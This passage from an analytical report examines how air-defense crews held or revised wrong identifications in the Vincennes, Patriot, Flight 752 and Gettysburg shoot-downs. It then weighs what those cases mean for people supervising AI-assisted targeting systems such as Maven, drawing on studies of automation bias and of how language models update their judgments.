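| 4 | Redesigned and ecological displays | Simulator tests with astronauts and nuclear operators | Unrecognized faults and monitoring |
| 5 | Simulator training | Review of new doctors' simulator sessions | Rates of error over a year |
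| 6 | Critics, separate assessments, early calls for help, interrupted displays and warnings | Mostly plausible reasoning, with little direct testing on crews | Little that bears on revising a diagnosis |

The order of the first two is debatable. The AI trial was a proper experiment, but its doctors could take their time over a written case. The evidence for a fresh viewpoint is less rigorous but comes from crews managing a plant as the fault developed. For such a crew, a colleague from outside the room is probably still the better choice, especially one who looks at the instruments before asking what the crew thinks.

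## Have air-defense crews held on to a wrong identification?

At least one crew has. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and fired on it about four minutes later, although their consoles showed it climbing normally. No other published air-defense case comes as close to a fixation error. In most of the others, the crew either accepted a machine's classification without considering an alternative or had almost no chance to discover the mistake.

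These failures look the same afterwards because each ends with a crew firing at the wrong aircraft, but they need different remedies. Bringing in someone with a fresh view may help a crew that is holding on to a wrong identification. It will do little for a crew whose radar is wrong, because the newcomer will look at the same radar.

### The airliner that the Vincennes took for a fighter

On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, whose team worked from the ship's data tapes. It also includes comments from two senior officers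 who reviewed his findings and partly disagreed.

The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civilian airport, Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and the crew had heard warnings of an attack around the July 4 weekend. The airliner took off 27 minutes late, flew toward the ship and did not answer its radio warnings.

The label "F-14" came from the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which queries an aircraft by radio and gets an automatic coded reply. About three minutes after takeoff, the ship's identification supervisor briefly received a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner was not sending it. An operator had to adjust the system by hand to keep querying a moving aircraft, and the supervisor had set it to the area around the airport. Signals traveled unusually far in that day's weather, so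 the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

| Minutes after takeoff | Distance in nautical miles | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft, and the crew label it "unidentified assumed hostile" |
| 3 | 40 | The supervisor announces an F-14 |
| 4 | 28 | The ship informs its headquarters that it intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 5 | 20 | The aircraft climbs through 10,000 feet, and the captain holds fire |
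| 6 | 15–16 | The crew start to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 7 | 9 | The captain fires at an aircraft that is above 13,000 feet and still climbing |

Most of the contrary evidence was available throughout. The aircraft climbed steadily, stayed inside a 20-mile-wide airway and kept sending the code that the airport's tower had assigned to it. The military code appeared only once. Five days earlier, ships in the area had received a message listing the flight's scheduled departure. The altitude was a better clue than the airway or the civilian code, which an attacker could use as a disguise.

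In the last minute, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who tracked aircraft, reported several times that this one was descending and speeding up. His console would have shown the opposite. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking his own console. He later said he "had no reason to doubt" the people he relied on.

Two Navy medical officers suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was sure he was watching an attack and so perceived what an attack would look like. Kristen Dotterway offered a different explanation in a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. The computer had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old number for a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who entered the old number would have seen that aircraft's falling altitude. If that happened,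 at least one crew member correctly read the altitude of the wrong aircraft, and the display is more to blame than the crew's expectations.

The coordinator also seems to have been trying to prevent cognitive lock-up. He said he kept calling out because his superiors were so absorbed in the gunboats that they were forgetting the aircraft. By the end he was reportedly yelling. His warnings kept attention on the track but also made a wrong reading sound more urgent.

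### Would a correct identification have saved the airliner?

The crew's belief meets most of Woods and colleagues' criteria for a fixation error. It was plausible at first, the context encouraged it, and the crew could have corrected the reports of a descent by glancing at a console. The belief lasted only about four minutes, but that was most of the time the crew had.

The criteria fit the adviser and the coordinator better than they fit the captain, William Rogers. He learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, and he considered the gunboats the more immediate danger. His large screen could not show altitude as it changed. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, his adviser asked to fire, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no electronic signals to support the identification, so he was evidently still open to contrary evidence. After that, however, he depended on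 verbal reports from people who had already made up their minds.

One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat information center, where the crew tracked aircraft and ships, disputed the F-14 label. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, wrote in 1989 that he had judged the aircraft not to be a threat. His account suggests that another crew could have reached the right conclusion, although he was writing with hindsight and his ship was not in a gun battle.

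Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the F-14 label had made little difference, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe also doubted that the altitude reports had been decisive. But General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", and he gave the adviser a letter of censure for failing to check it. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and the Secretary of Defense agreed.

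Crowe's argument is stronger on the label than on the altitude. Rogers already believed he was facing an F-14 when he held fire at 20 miles, so the label was not enough to make him shoot. He changed his mind in the next two minutes, perhaps because of the reported descent or because the aircraft was getting too close.

Rogers could not safely count on having another minute, though it is hard to say exactly how much time he had. According to the intelligence the ship had received, an F-14 would need to come within two miles to drop ordinary bombs. The aircraft was nine miles away and closing at five to six miles a minute, so it would reach that range in 70 to 84 seconds. He may have had less time than that, because Iran also had air-to-surface missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, and the ship needed some distance to use its own missiles.

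Crowe's argument also makes the idea of fixation harder to apply to air defense. A doctor who gives up a diagnosis usually stops treating the patient for it. On the Vincennes, giving up the F-14 label would not have been enough to stop the attack. Even if the crew had become unsure what the aircraft was, they would have gone on treating it as hostile until something showed that it was harmless, so they had to identify it as an airliner.

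The mistake persisted for a time after the shooting. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe's first public account also said the aircraft was diving and flying outside its airway. Fogarty's team used the ship's tapes to correct both points.

### Patriot crews and a machine's classification

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, and in both cases the machine made the first error. On March 23, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query but received no answer. The operators believed the missile was heading toward them and had about a minute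 to decide whether to fire.

A British board of inquiry concluded that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the operators had a poorer picture of the air traffic. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the operators had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

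This case is closer to automation bias and was probably not a fixation error. The operators had formed no theory of their own, and they received no strong cue that the computer was wrong. The missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the computer's classification, although a fault in the jet's equipment could also explain it. Even so, "bias" may be unfair to operators who had a minute to respond and little else to consult. Waiting would have helped only because the computer happened to be wrong, and it could have killed them if a real missile had been approaching.

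In the second case, on April 2, a Patriot battery shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The crew received an order to ready the launchers, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they did. On this account, the crew had no chance to reconsider a decision to fire because they did not know that readying the launchers would make the system fire.

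So many aircraft were flying that some mistakes were likely. A task force of the U.S. Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties with about 60 Patriot units in the area. The units therefore had millions of opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, an error rate of one in a million would produce two false classifications. Each crew involved would see a single, urgent event and might have no experience of the system being wrong.

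### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air-defense unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier, and its troops expected a counterattack. The Jersey Evening Post reported that the troops appeared to have mistaken the plane for a missile, though Iran's civil aviation investigators did not acknowledge this in their first detailed report.

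The investigators attributed the mistake to a misaligned radar. Agence France-Presse's *Iran blames misaligned radar* quotes their finding that someone had set up the unit's radar with a "107-degree error", which "initiated a hazard chain" of further mistakes. An error of that size could make an aircraft to the southeast appear to be in the west-southwest, so an airliner leaving the airport would seem to be coming from somewhere else.

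Checking the radar again would not have revealed the error, so evidence of it had to come from outside the unit, for example from a command center that knew which flights had departed. According to the Iranian investigators, the operator tried to report the target, but the message did not get through. They also found that the operator fired without a commander's authorization (Sunrise Radio, *Ukraine rejects report*).

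The air-defense crew had little time to resolve this. The plane crashed about six minutes after takeoff, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity*, and the first missile had hit it well before that.

If the Iranian account is right, the operator misidentified the plane and had almost no usable chance to correct the mistake. The investigators listed several moments when someone could have prevented the shoot-down, but preventing it didn't require correcting the identification. The operator could have spared the plane by following the rules and waiting for permission to fire, while still believing it was a missile.

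Others dispute this account. Iran denied responsibility for several days, until Western governments presented evidence that it had shot the plane down. According to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021), the final report by Iran's civil aviation body again blamed an operator's mistake. Ukraine rejected the report as a "cynical attempt" to conceal the truth. Classifying this case therefore means relying on a government's investigation of its own forces.

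### The Gettysburg fires on its own side

The most recent case with published findings is from December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two U.S. Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. Both were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was protecting. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed just behind the other jet.

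The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had attacked the ships with missiles and drones that night, sooner than the Americans expected. The Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account based on the Navy's investigation, reports that watchstanders on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The system showed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

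IFF and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, should have shown that the jets were friendly. Both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. But according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the watchstanders did not know that the IFF system was not working properly. The ship had also kept its radar coverage reduced until shortly before the shooting because its helicopter was landing.

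An invented example shows why it mattered so much that the crew didn't know about the faults. Suppose each system, when it works, fails to show a friendly jet one time in 20, and a missile never shows up as friendly. If both systems are silent, the evidence favors a missile by 20 × 20, or 400:1. But if each system is faulty and misses half of all friendly jets, the same silence favors a missile by only 2 × 2, or 4:1. The display looks the same in both cases, so the crew could have judged how strong the evidence was only if someone had told them about the faults.

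This resembles the Patriot cases because the crew relied too heavily on technology that was wrong. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticized people throughout the chain of command for this reliance and for failing to notice red flags or voice concerns. But the published accounts do not establish whether a computer or a person first identified the jets as missiles, so the crew may have accepted a machine's classification or drawn their own conclusion when the machine gave none.

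The second shot may have been a fixation error. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute. Around the time of the first shot, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had identified as a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Both cues clearly contradicted the identification, yet for almost five minutes the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire.

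This is not enough to show that the Gettysburg's captain refused to revise the identification. The War Zone reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. A person who hears "Stop shooting at us" and carries on may be fixated, but someone who never hears it has received no cue to revise. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO blog post that the Navy has not confirmed, describes a similar problem inside the ship. An operator apparently reported what they knew by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the computer system delayed the report.

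The Navy's investigators were more certain, finding that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

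But that finding concerns the whole strike group. People on the carrier may have had information that would have prevented the shooting, while the cruiser's captain did not. The investigators also wrote that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the crew could not help him regain it. The Navy's own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), emphasizes too little joint training and poor cohesion across the group. The cruiser had been with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days. It therefore seems likely that the first shot was mainly a failure to share information, and that only the second might have involved a refusal to revise the identification.

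### Shoot-downs in 2026

Two later incidents involved American aircraft, but no published findings allow us to classify either one. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's announcement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), gives no cause. In New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, the writer asks whether the crew or the software failed to recognize the jets' IFF signals. The answer would largely determine what kind of failure this was.

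On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary assessment was that another U.S. aircraft had targeted it by mistake (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The Pentagon has since decided to use the term "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The new term describes the result but not whether a person, a machine or missing information caused it.

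### The identifications that crews corrected

Like reports on air crashes, these cases can't show how often crews correct a wrong identification in time. The Vincennes investigators counted at least 1,775 commercial flights through the airspace controlled from Oman in one week that July, and Navy ships challenged some of the airliners in the region by radio. Nobody seems to have published how often a crew first believed a challenged aircraft was hostile.

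The Gettysburg crew may have corrected a wrong identification of a third friendly jet, which they tracked but did not fire at. They may instead have held fire for some other reason, such as an order. Knowing why they held fire would be as useful as knowing why they fired at the other two, but the Navy redacted much of the investigation before publishing it.

Even good records leave doubt about what a crew believed. Fogarty's team had second-by-second data from the Vincennes, including which buttons operators pressed. The data differed so much from the crew's testimony that the team asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. The team could establish from the tapes that the aircraft was climbing, but not why people remembered it descending.

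## Which of these conditions are present when a person supervises automated targeting?

Most of these conditions are present, but not all in the same job. An air-defense operator may have a minute to decide about an approaching aircraft and cannot safely wait. Someone choosing targets for a strike can usually wait, but relies on software to find the targets and may never learn of a mistake. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a targeting supervisor receives a wrong classification and then a series of cues that contradict it. Parts of the comparison are therefore based on how the systems work rather than on how people have behaved with them.

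### What the supervisor sees and decides

The U.S. military uses the Maven Smart System for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, bases its description on Pentagon demonstrations and documents from Palantir, the system's main contractor. Maven puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data on a single map. In 2024 the version at U.S. Central Command drew on 179 sources.

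Computer-vision software searches live video for possible targets, labels them and puts each one in a yellow box. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user can select one of these targets, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare these options by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on video.

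Large language models play a smaller part. Defense One (2026) reported that Claude, the model Maven was using at the time, helped coordinate the other software but did not recommend targets itself. CSIS adds that such models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. That is the average interval between targets, not the time a supervisor had for each decision, because many people worked in parallel and planners could have chosen fixed targets long before. But if each target had needed ten minutes of one person's attention that day, the work would have kept about seven people busy around the clock.

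Air-defense operators see tracks appear on their displays and have to decide whether to fire before the object arrives. They don't search for targets, so the comparison below puts them in a separate column from operators who do. "Shown" means a documented engagement or a description of a working system includes the condition. "Plausible" means the work makes the condition likely but there is no clear published case, and "absent" means the condition usually doesn't apply.

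| Condition | Air defense | Choosing targets to strike |
|---|---|---|
| An early label colors later evidence | Shown | Plausible |
| A fused track hides disagreement between sensors | Plausible | Plausible |
| An inferred identity looks like a measurement | Shown | Plausible |
| Several engagements compete for attention | Shown | Plausible |
| False alarms teach people to discount warnings | Plausible | Plausible |
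| An opponent misleads the supervisor on purpose | Plausible | Plausible |
| The machine forms the first hypothesis | Shown | Shown |
| The supervisor has only seconds or minutes | Shown | Absent for most fixed targets |
| Acting ends the chance to revise | Shown | Shown |
| Feedback on errors is poor | Plausible | Shown |
| Waiting is dangerous | Shown | Absent for most fixed targets |

### Labels, tracks and alarms

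On the Vincennes, a single military code led the crew to expect an attack, which affected how they interpreted what they heard afterwards. Maven labels an object before anyone has looked at it. If it marks a truck as a missile launcher, an analyst may take the truck's covered load for a missile when they might otherwise have taken it for pipes.

Fusing data from many sensors saves time. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, as saying that people used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analyzing it. But if one sensor shows an aircraft climbing and another shows it descending, a fused track may display only one altitude, so the operator loses a discrepant cue and may not know it existed. No published investigation has traced a wrong engagement to such a loss, although it would be hard to detect afterwards unless the system had stored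 the separate readings.

An object's identity is usually inferred, even when it appears beside a measured position. Software that tracks objects through video can also transfer an identity to the wrong object. *SAM3Dual* (2026), which describes a video-tracking contest entry, reports that this can happen when the target disappears and a similar object is nearby when it returns. The software then marks a real object's position correctly but gives it the wrong identity. Newer models may do better. In *Ask About the Right Moment* (2026), openly available video models lost track of which cup hid an object in a shell game, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 solved the same games.

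Even a correct label may leave out what matters most. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts an attack during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were laborers going home from an olive press. The software was apparently right that there was a vehicle, but an analyst who confirmed the label "vehicle" would not have established whether the men inside were a threat.

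On the Vincennes, engagements competed for the captain's attention, and he was more worried about the gunboats than the aircraft. In strike planning, the order of the work could also encourage cognitive lock-up. Participants in the fire experiments were most reluctant to switch tasks when they were nearly finished, and a user who has selected a target and compared aircraft for the strike has only one step left. That user might put off dealing with a warning about a different strike, though nobody seems to have tested this.

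Faster software can add to the competition, because somebody still has to choose among the options it generates. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, reports that machines in one U.S. Air Force experiment made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people alone.

### An opponent who plans the garden path

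An opponent can decide which cues the supervisor will see first and how strong they will be, whereas faults in pumps and engines produce misleading cues only by accident. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German commanders that the main invasion of France would come near Calais. The landings in Normandy were a very strong discrepant cue, but the Germans kept large forces near Calais for weeks because the deception had prepared them to see Normandy as a diversion.

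Garden-path problems are normally rare, but an opponent who finds out which signs a system relies on can make them common by producing those signs repeatedly. Experience from before the deception began may then make the supervisor more confident and less accurate.

The possibility of deception also weakens evidence that a target is harmless. Suppose that 95 percent of airliners send a civilian code and only 5 percent of attacking aircraft do. An airliner is then 19 times as likely as an attacker to send the code. If the enemy disguises half of its attackers, the ratio falls to 1.9. A supervisor who believes the enemy is doing this will discount the code just as much, even if the belief is wrong. Someone fixated on a hostile identification can therefore always explain innocent-looking evidence as deception, an explanation rarely available to an engineer dealing with a leaking pipe.

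An opponent can also cause false alarms on purpose. Egypt repeatedly mobilized its troops for exercises before it attacked Israel in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence took the final buildup for another exercise. An opponent today could send drones toward an air-defense battery every night until its operators stop reacting quickly.

Deception also undermines a sensible way of dividing work between people and AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment and calculated that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones. But a good decoy will make the software confident, so under that policy no person would look at the cases an opponent had prepared most carefully.

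### Less time, no way back and little feedback

The Patriot operators who shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to find their mistake, far less time than the crews at Three Mile Island and Kegworth had. Critics at a Washington hearing warned that AI targeting may move too fast for humans to check at all (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

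Less time makes a wrong decision more likely, but the error may not be fixation, because the operator may have had no chance to revise the decision. Fixation is a greater danger in strike planning, where a wrong identification can go uncorrected through days of surveillance.

An operator usually cannot undo a shot. Operators can abort or divert some weapons in flight, or withhold a second shot, but these chances last seconds or minutes. In a power plant, an operator who closes a valve and watches the pressure may discover a wrong diagnosis in time to correct it. An operator learns much less from video of a missile strike about whether the target was identified correctly, because the video looks similar whether or not the people in the building were soldiers.

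Supervisors may not find out later either. The U.S. military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and has never released the results of a second review, according to Shabibi. It also keeps secret how many strikes Maven assisted. Shabibi's companion article in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Outsiders don't know which strikes involved the software, so they can't tell whether it caused the rise in deaths.

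Air-defense crews who shoot down an airliner or a friendly jet usually learn of the mistake within hours. But few crews fire at a real target, so most get little feedback outside training.

The two jobs differ most clearly in the danger of waiting. An air-defense operator who waits may be killed. An analyst who has doubts about a suspected weapons store in a building can keep watching, and the main drawback is delay. A moving target may escape, which adds pressure but does not normally endanger the analyst.

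### Do people follow a machine that misidentifies an aircraft?

The main experiments on automation bias in military identification use pictures of aircraft. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify it. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether it was right.

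Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, people who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. Some of the changes were improvements, so these rates alone do not measure automation bias.

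In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants of similar age who had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's answer against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
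|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

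The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call the result algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but they seem to have also included rounds in which it agreed with the cadet. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and 44 percent of rounds had AI advice, which makes about 519 easy rounds with advice, and the researchers counted 516. A cadet who was already right had no reason to change, so many of these "rejections" were probably agreement.

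In the experiment, the people who come closest to showing fixation are those who start with a wrong answer, hear the right one and do not change. The published totals do not separate them from people who were right all along. People who follow wrong advice do nearly the opposite of fixating, since they give up a correct identification too easily.

The experiment also put participants in an easier position than many supervisors face. They looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before they received the machine's advice, whereas an air-defense operator often sees the machine's label first. Participants received one piece of advice about one still picture, and no later evidence that could have made them reconsider.

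The experiment also does not establish that training protected the cadets. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people who get into West Point differ from other students in many ways. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The U.S. Army is developing a standardized eight-hour course for Maven operators.

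Research outside the military gives some reason to expect less automation bias from professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake. Evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. However, these experts could presumably take longer than a minute, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

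### Does the machine keep to an early classification?

Automation could make fixation worse if the software kept its first answer when it should have changed it. There are no published tests of this on working targeting systems, but researchers have recently tested AI models by giving them medical and other evidence in stages. The results are mixed and depend heavily on the model and on whether it is shown its earlier answer.

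Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, had models use the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients to estimate the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In one experiment, they kept the patient's data the same and changed only the earlier estimate they gave the models. Raising that estimate from 10 to 90 percent raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points on average.

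The models generally did worse when given an earlier estimate, though some influence from it could be reasonable, since it may reflect information that is no longer in view. When the main model was given its own previous estimate, its error increased in 46 percent of cases and decreased in 30 percent. A warning that the previous estimate might be wrong made the error slightly larger.

The main model's estimate also changed more with bad news than with good news. Strong evidence that a patient was getting worse raised the estimate by 45 points, while equally strong evidence of improvement lowered it by 26. If air defense software had the same tendency, it would label an aircraft hostile more readily than it would remove that label. But the models in this study were small, and there is no evidence that targeting software behaves this way.

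*DERELAB* (2026) tested models on problems in which later statements can undercut an earlier conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which has since been replaced, correctly changed its answer from "yes" to "no" only 3.5 percent of the time, while Google's much smaller Gemma-4-12B had only a slight bias. Several models recognized that a new statement weakened the conclusion but still answered "yes", much like the heart specialists who counted the missing click against their diagnosis but kept the diagnosis.

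Other studies suggest that models can revise their early beliefs. The models in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) often corrected wrong diagnoses as more evidence arrived, especially if they had waited to answer. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested reasoning models that chose a series of experiments. It found no sign that their beliefs became entrenched, and the first results seemed to replace most of what the models had assumed beforehand. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026), models that started from a misleading instruction still found the correct rule.

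A model can also stay wrong for a long time without being committed to an earlier diagnosis. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, asked models for a new diagnosis at each step without showing them the previous one. They often failed because they had not requested the most useful facts. Giving them the best missing fact corrected a wrong diagnosis 39 percentage points more often than giving them another fact from the same case. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) looked at models that had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early. When shown the evidence they would have received by waiting, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49 to 78 percent of these cases. Firing early has the same drawback, since the evidence that would have corrected the mistake arrives too late to prevent the strike.

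Designers therefore have some control over the problem. If the software assesses a track from scratch each time, its previous answer cannot influence the new one, though it may repeat the same mistake for the same reason. Carrying the classification forward provides continuity, which is necessary when a target disappears behind a hill, but it may also preserve an error.

### Which remedies still work?

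Calling in a colleague probably won't help an air-defense crew with a minute to decide. It is still practical in strike planning, especially if the colleague sees the original video without the software's label. Checking thousands of detections this way would take too many people, but a unit could do it for every target where civilians may be present and for a random sample of the rest. The sample would also provide some of the missing feedback on errors.

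An air-defense crew needs the second view, perhaps from a command center, to be ready before the aircraft appears. That requires a working connection, which both the Iranian unit near Tehran and the Gettysburg lacked.

A second machine is fast enough to help in either job. *When Trackers Fail* (2026) describes a model that checks whether a video tracker is still following the right object. The model is instructed to find the object in the picture before looking at the tracker's answer, which is the same precaution as asking a newcomer for an opinion before sharing the crew's. But the model is also given a picture of the object to look for. If somebody mistook a farm truck for a missile launcher at the start, the model will correctly confirm that the tracker is still following the truck, but it won't catch the original mistake.

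Better displays should carry over to targeting because they take no extra time to use. A display could show which parts of an identification the system measured and which it inferred, how old each part is, and whether the sensors disagree. It could also show when an identification system is faulty. The Gettysburg crew did not know that theirs was. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a display would make a targeting supervisor revise a wrong identification. The nuclear displays at Halden helped mainly before the first alarm.

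Checklists could also work if they are very short. One could require the crew to confirm an aircraft's altitude on a second console before firing, which nobody did on the Vincennes. The rule would have to be set in advance, because a crew that believes it is under attack is unlikely to invent one.

Gaining time is harder than in medicine but sometimes possible. A ship may be able to turn away, jam an attacker's radar or launch decoys while its crew keeps trying to identify the aircraft. Like treating a patient's low blood pressure before finding the cause, these measures reduce the danger before the crew knows what the aircraft is. But they may fail, and a battery on land has fewer of them.

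General warnings about bias look like the weakest remedy. It was doubtful that they helped people even in hospitals, and Zeng and Zhang found that the equivalent instruction did not help their model.

### Does automation remove fixation or move it?

Software has some advantages over a crew. It can monitor every track at once, so tracking a gunboat need not interfere with tracking an aircraft. It can also recalculate a classification whenever new data arrives, as the Patriot's computer would probably have done with the Tornado.

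People may be the ones who resist the evidence. Participants in the fact-checking experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute more to the participants' overconfidence in their own judgment than to distrust of the AI. Kahn and colleagues say that the Vincennes's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. The official investigation supports only a weaker version, in which the ship's computer had the correct altitude but no machine had identified the aircraft to the crew as an airliner.

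Machines can also outperform people at planning. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports an Air Force experiment in which the best AI system produced plans in under a minute and 97 percent of them were workable, compared with about 19 minutes and 48 percent for people. But the experiment did not involve identifying targets, and a workable plan is useless if the target is wrong.

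The opposing argument is that someone's early judgment still decides the outcome, but the person makes it at a different time and place. The Patriot's designers chose its overly broad criteria long before the Tornado appeared, and the operators could not see that judgment on their screens or revise it. Commanders make a similar choice when they decide how confident the software must be before they will act. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, places the main risk in how people use military AI, including their tendency to rely on it despite contradictory evidence.

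Two batteries running the same software on similar data will also probably make the same mistake, whereas separate crews may see the same aircraft differently, as the commander of the Sides said he did.

The first argument is more convincing for lock-up, and the second for fixation. A machine that monitors every track solves much of the problem of neglected tracks, at least until decisions pile up for the person who has to approve them. But a supervisor who no longer diagnoses each aircraft still has to judge whether the system is working properly, and the belief that it is can become fixed too. That belief starts out reasonable because the system is usually right, and every engagement that seems to go well reinforces it. If nobody checks who was in the vehicle, some of those engagements will have gone badly.
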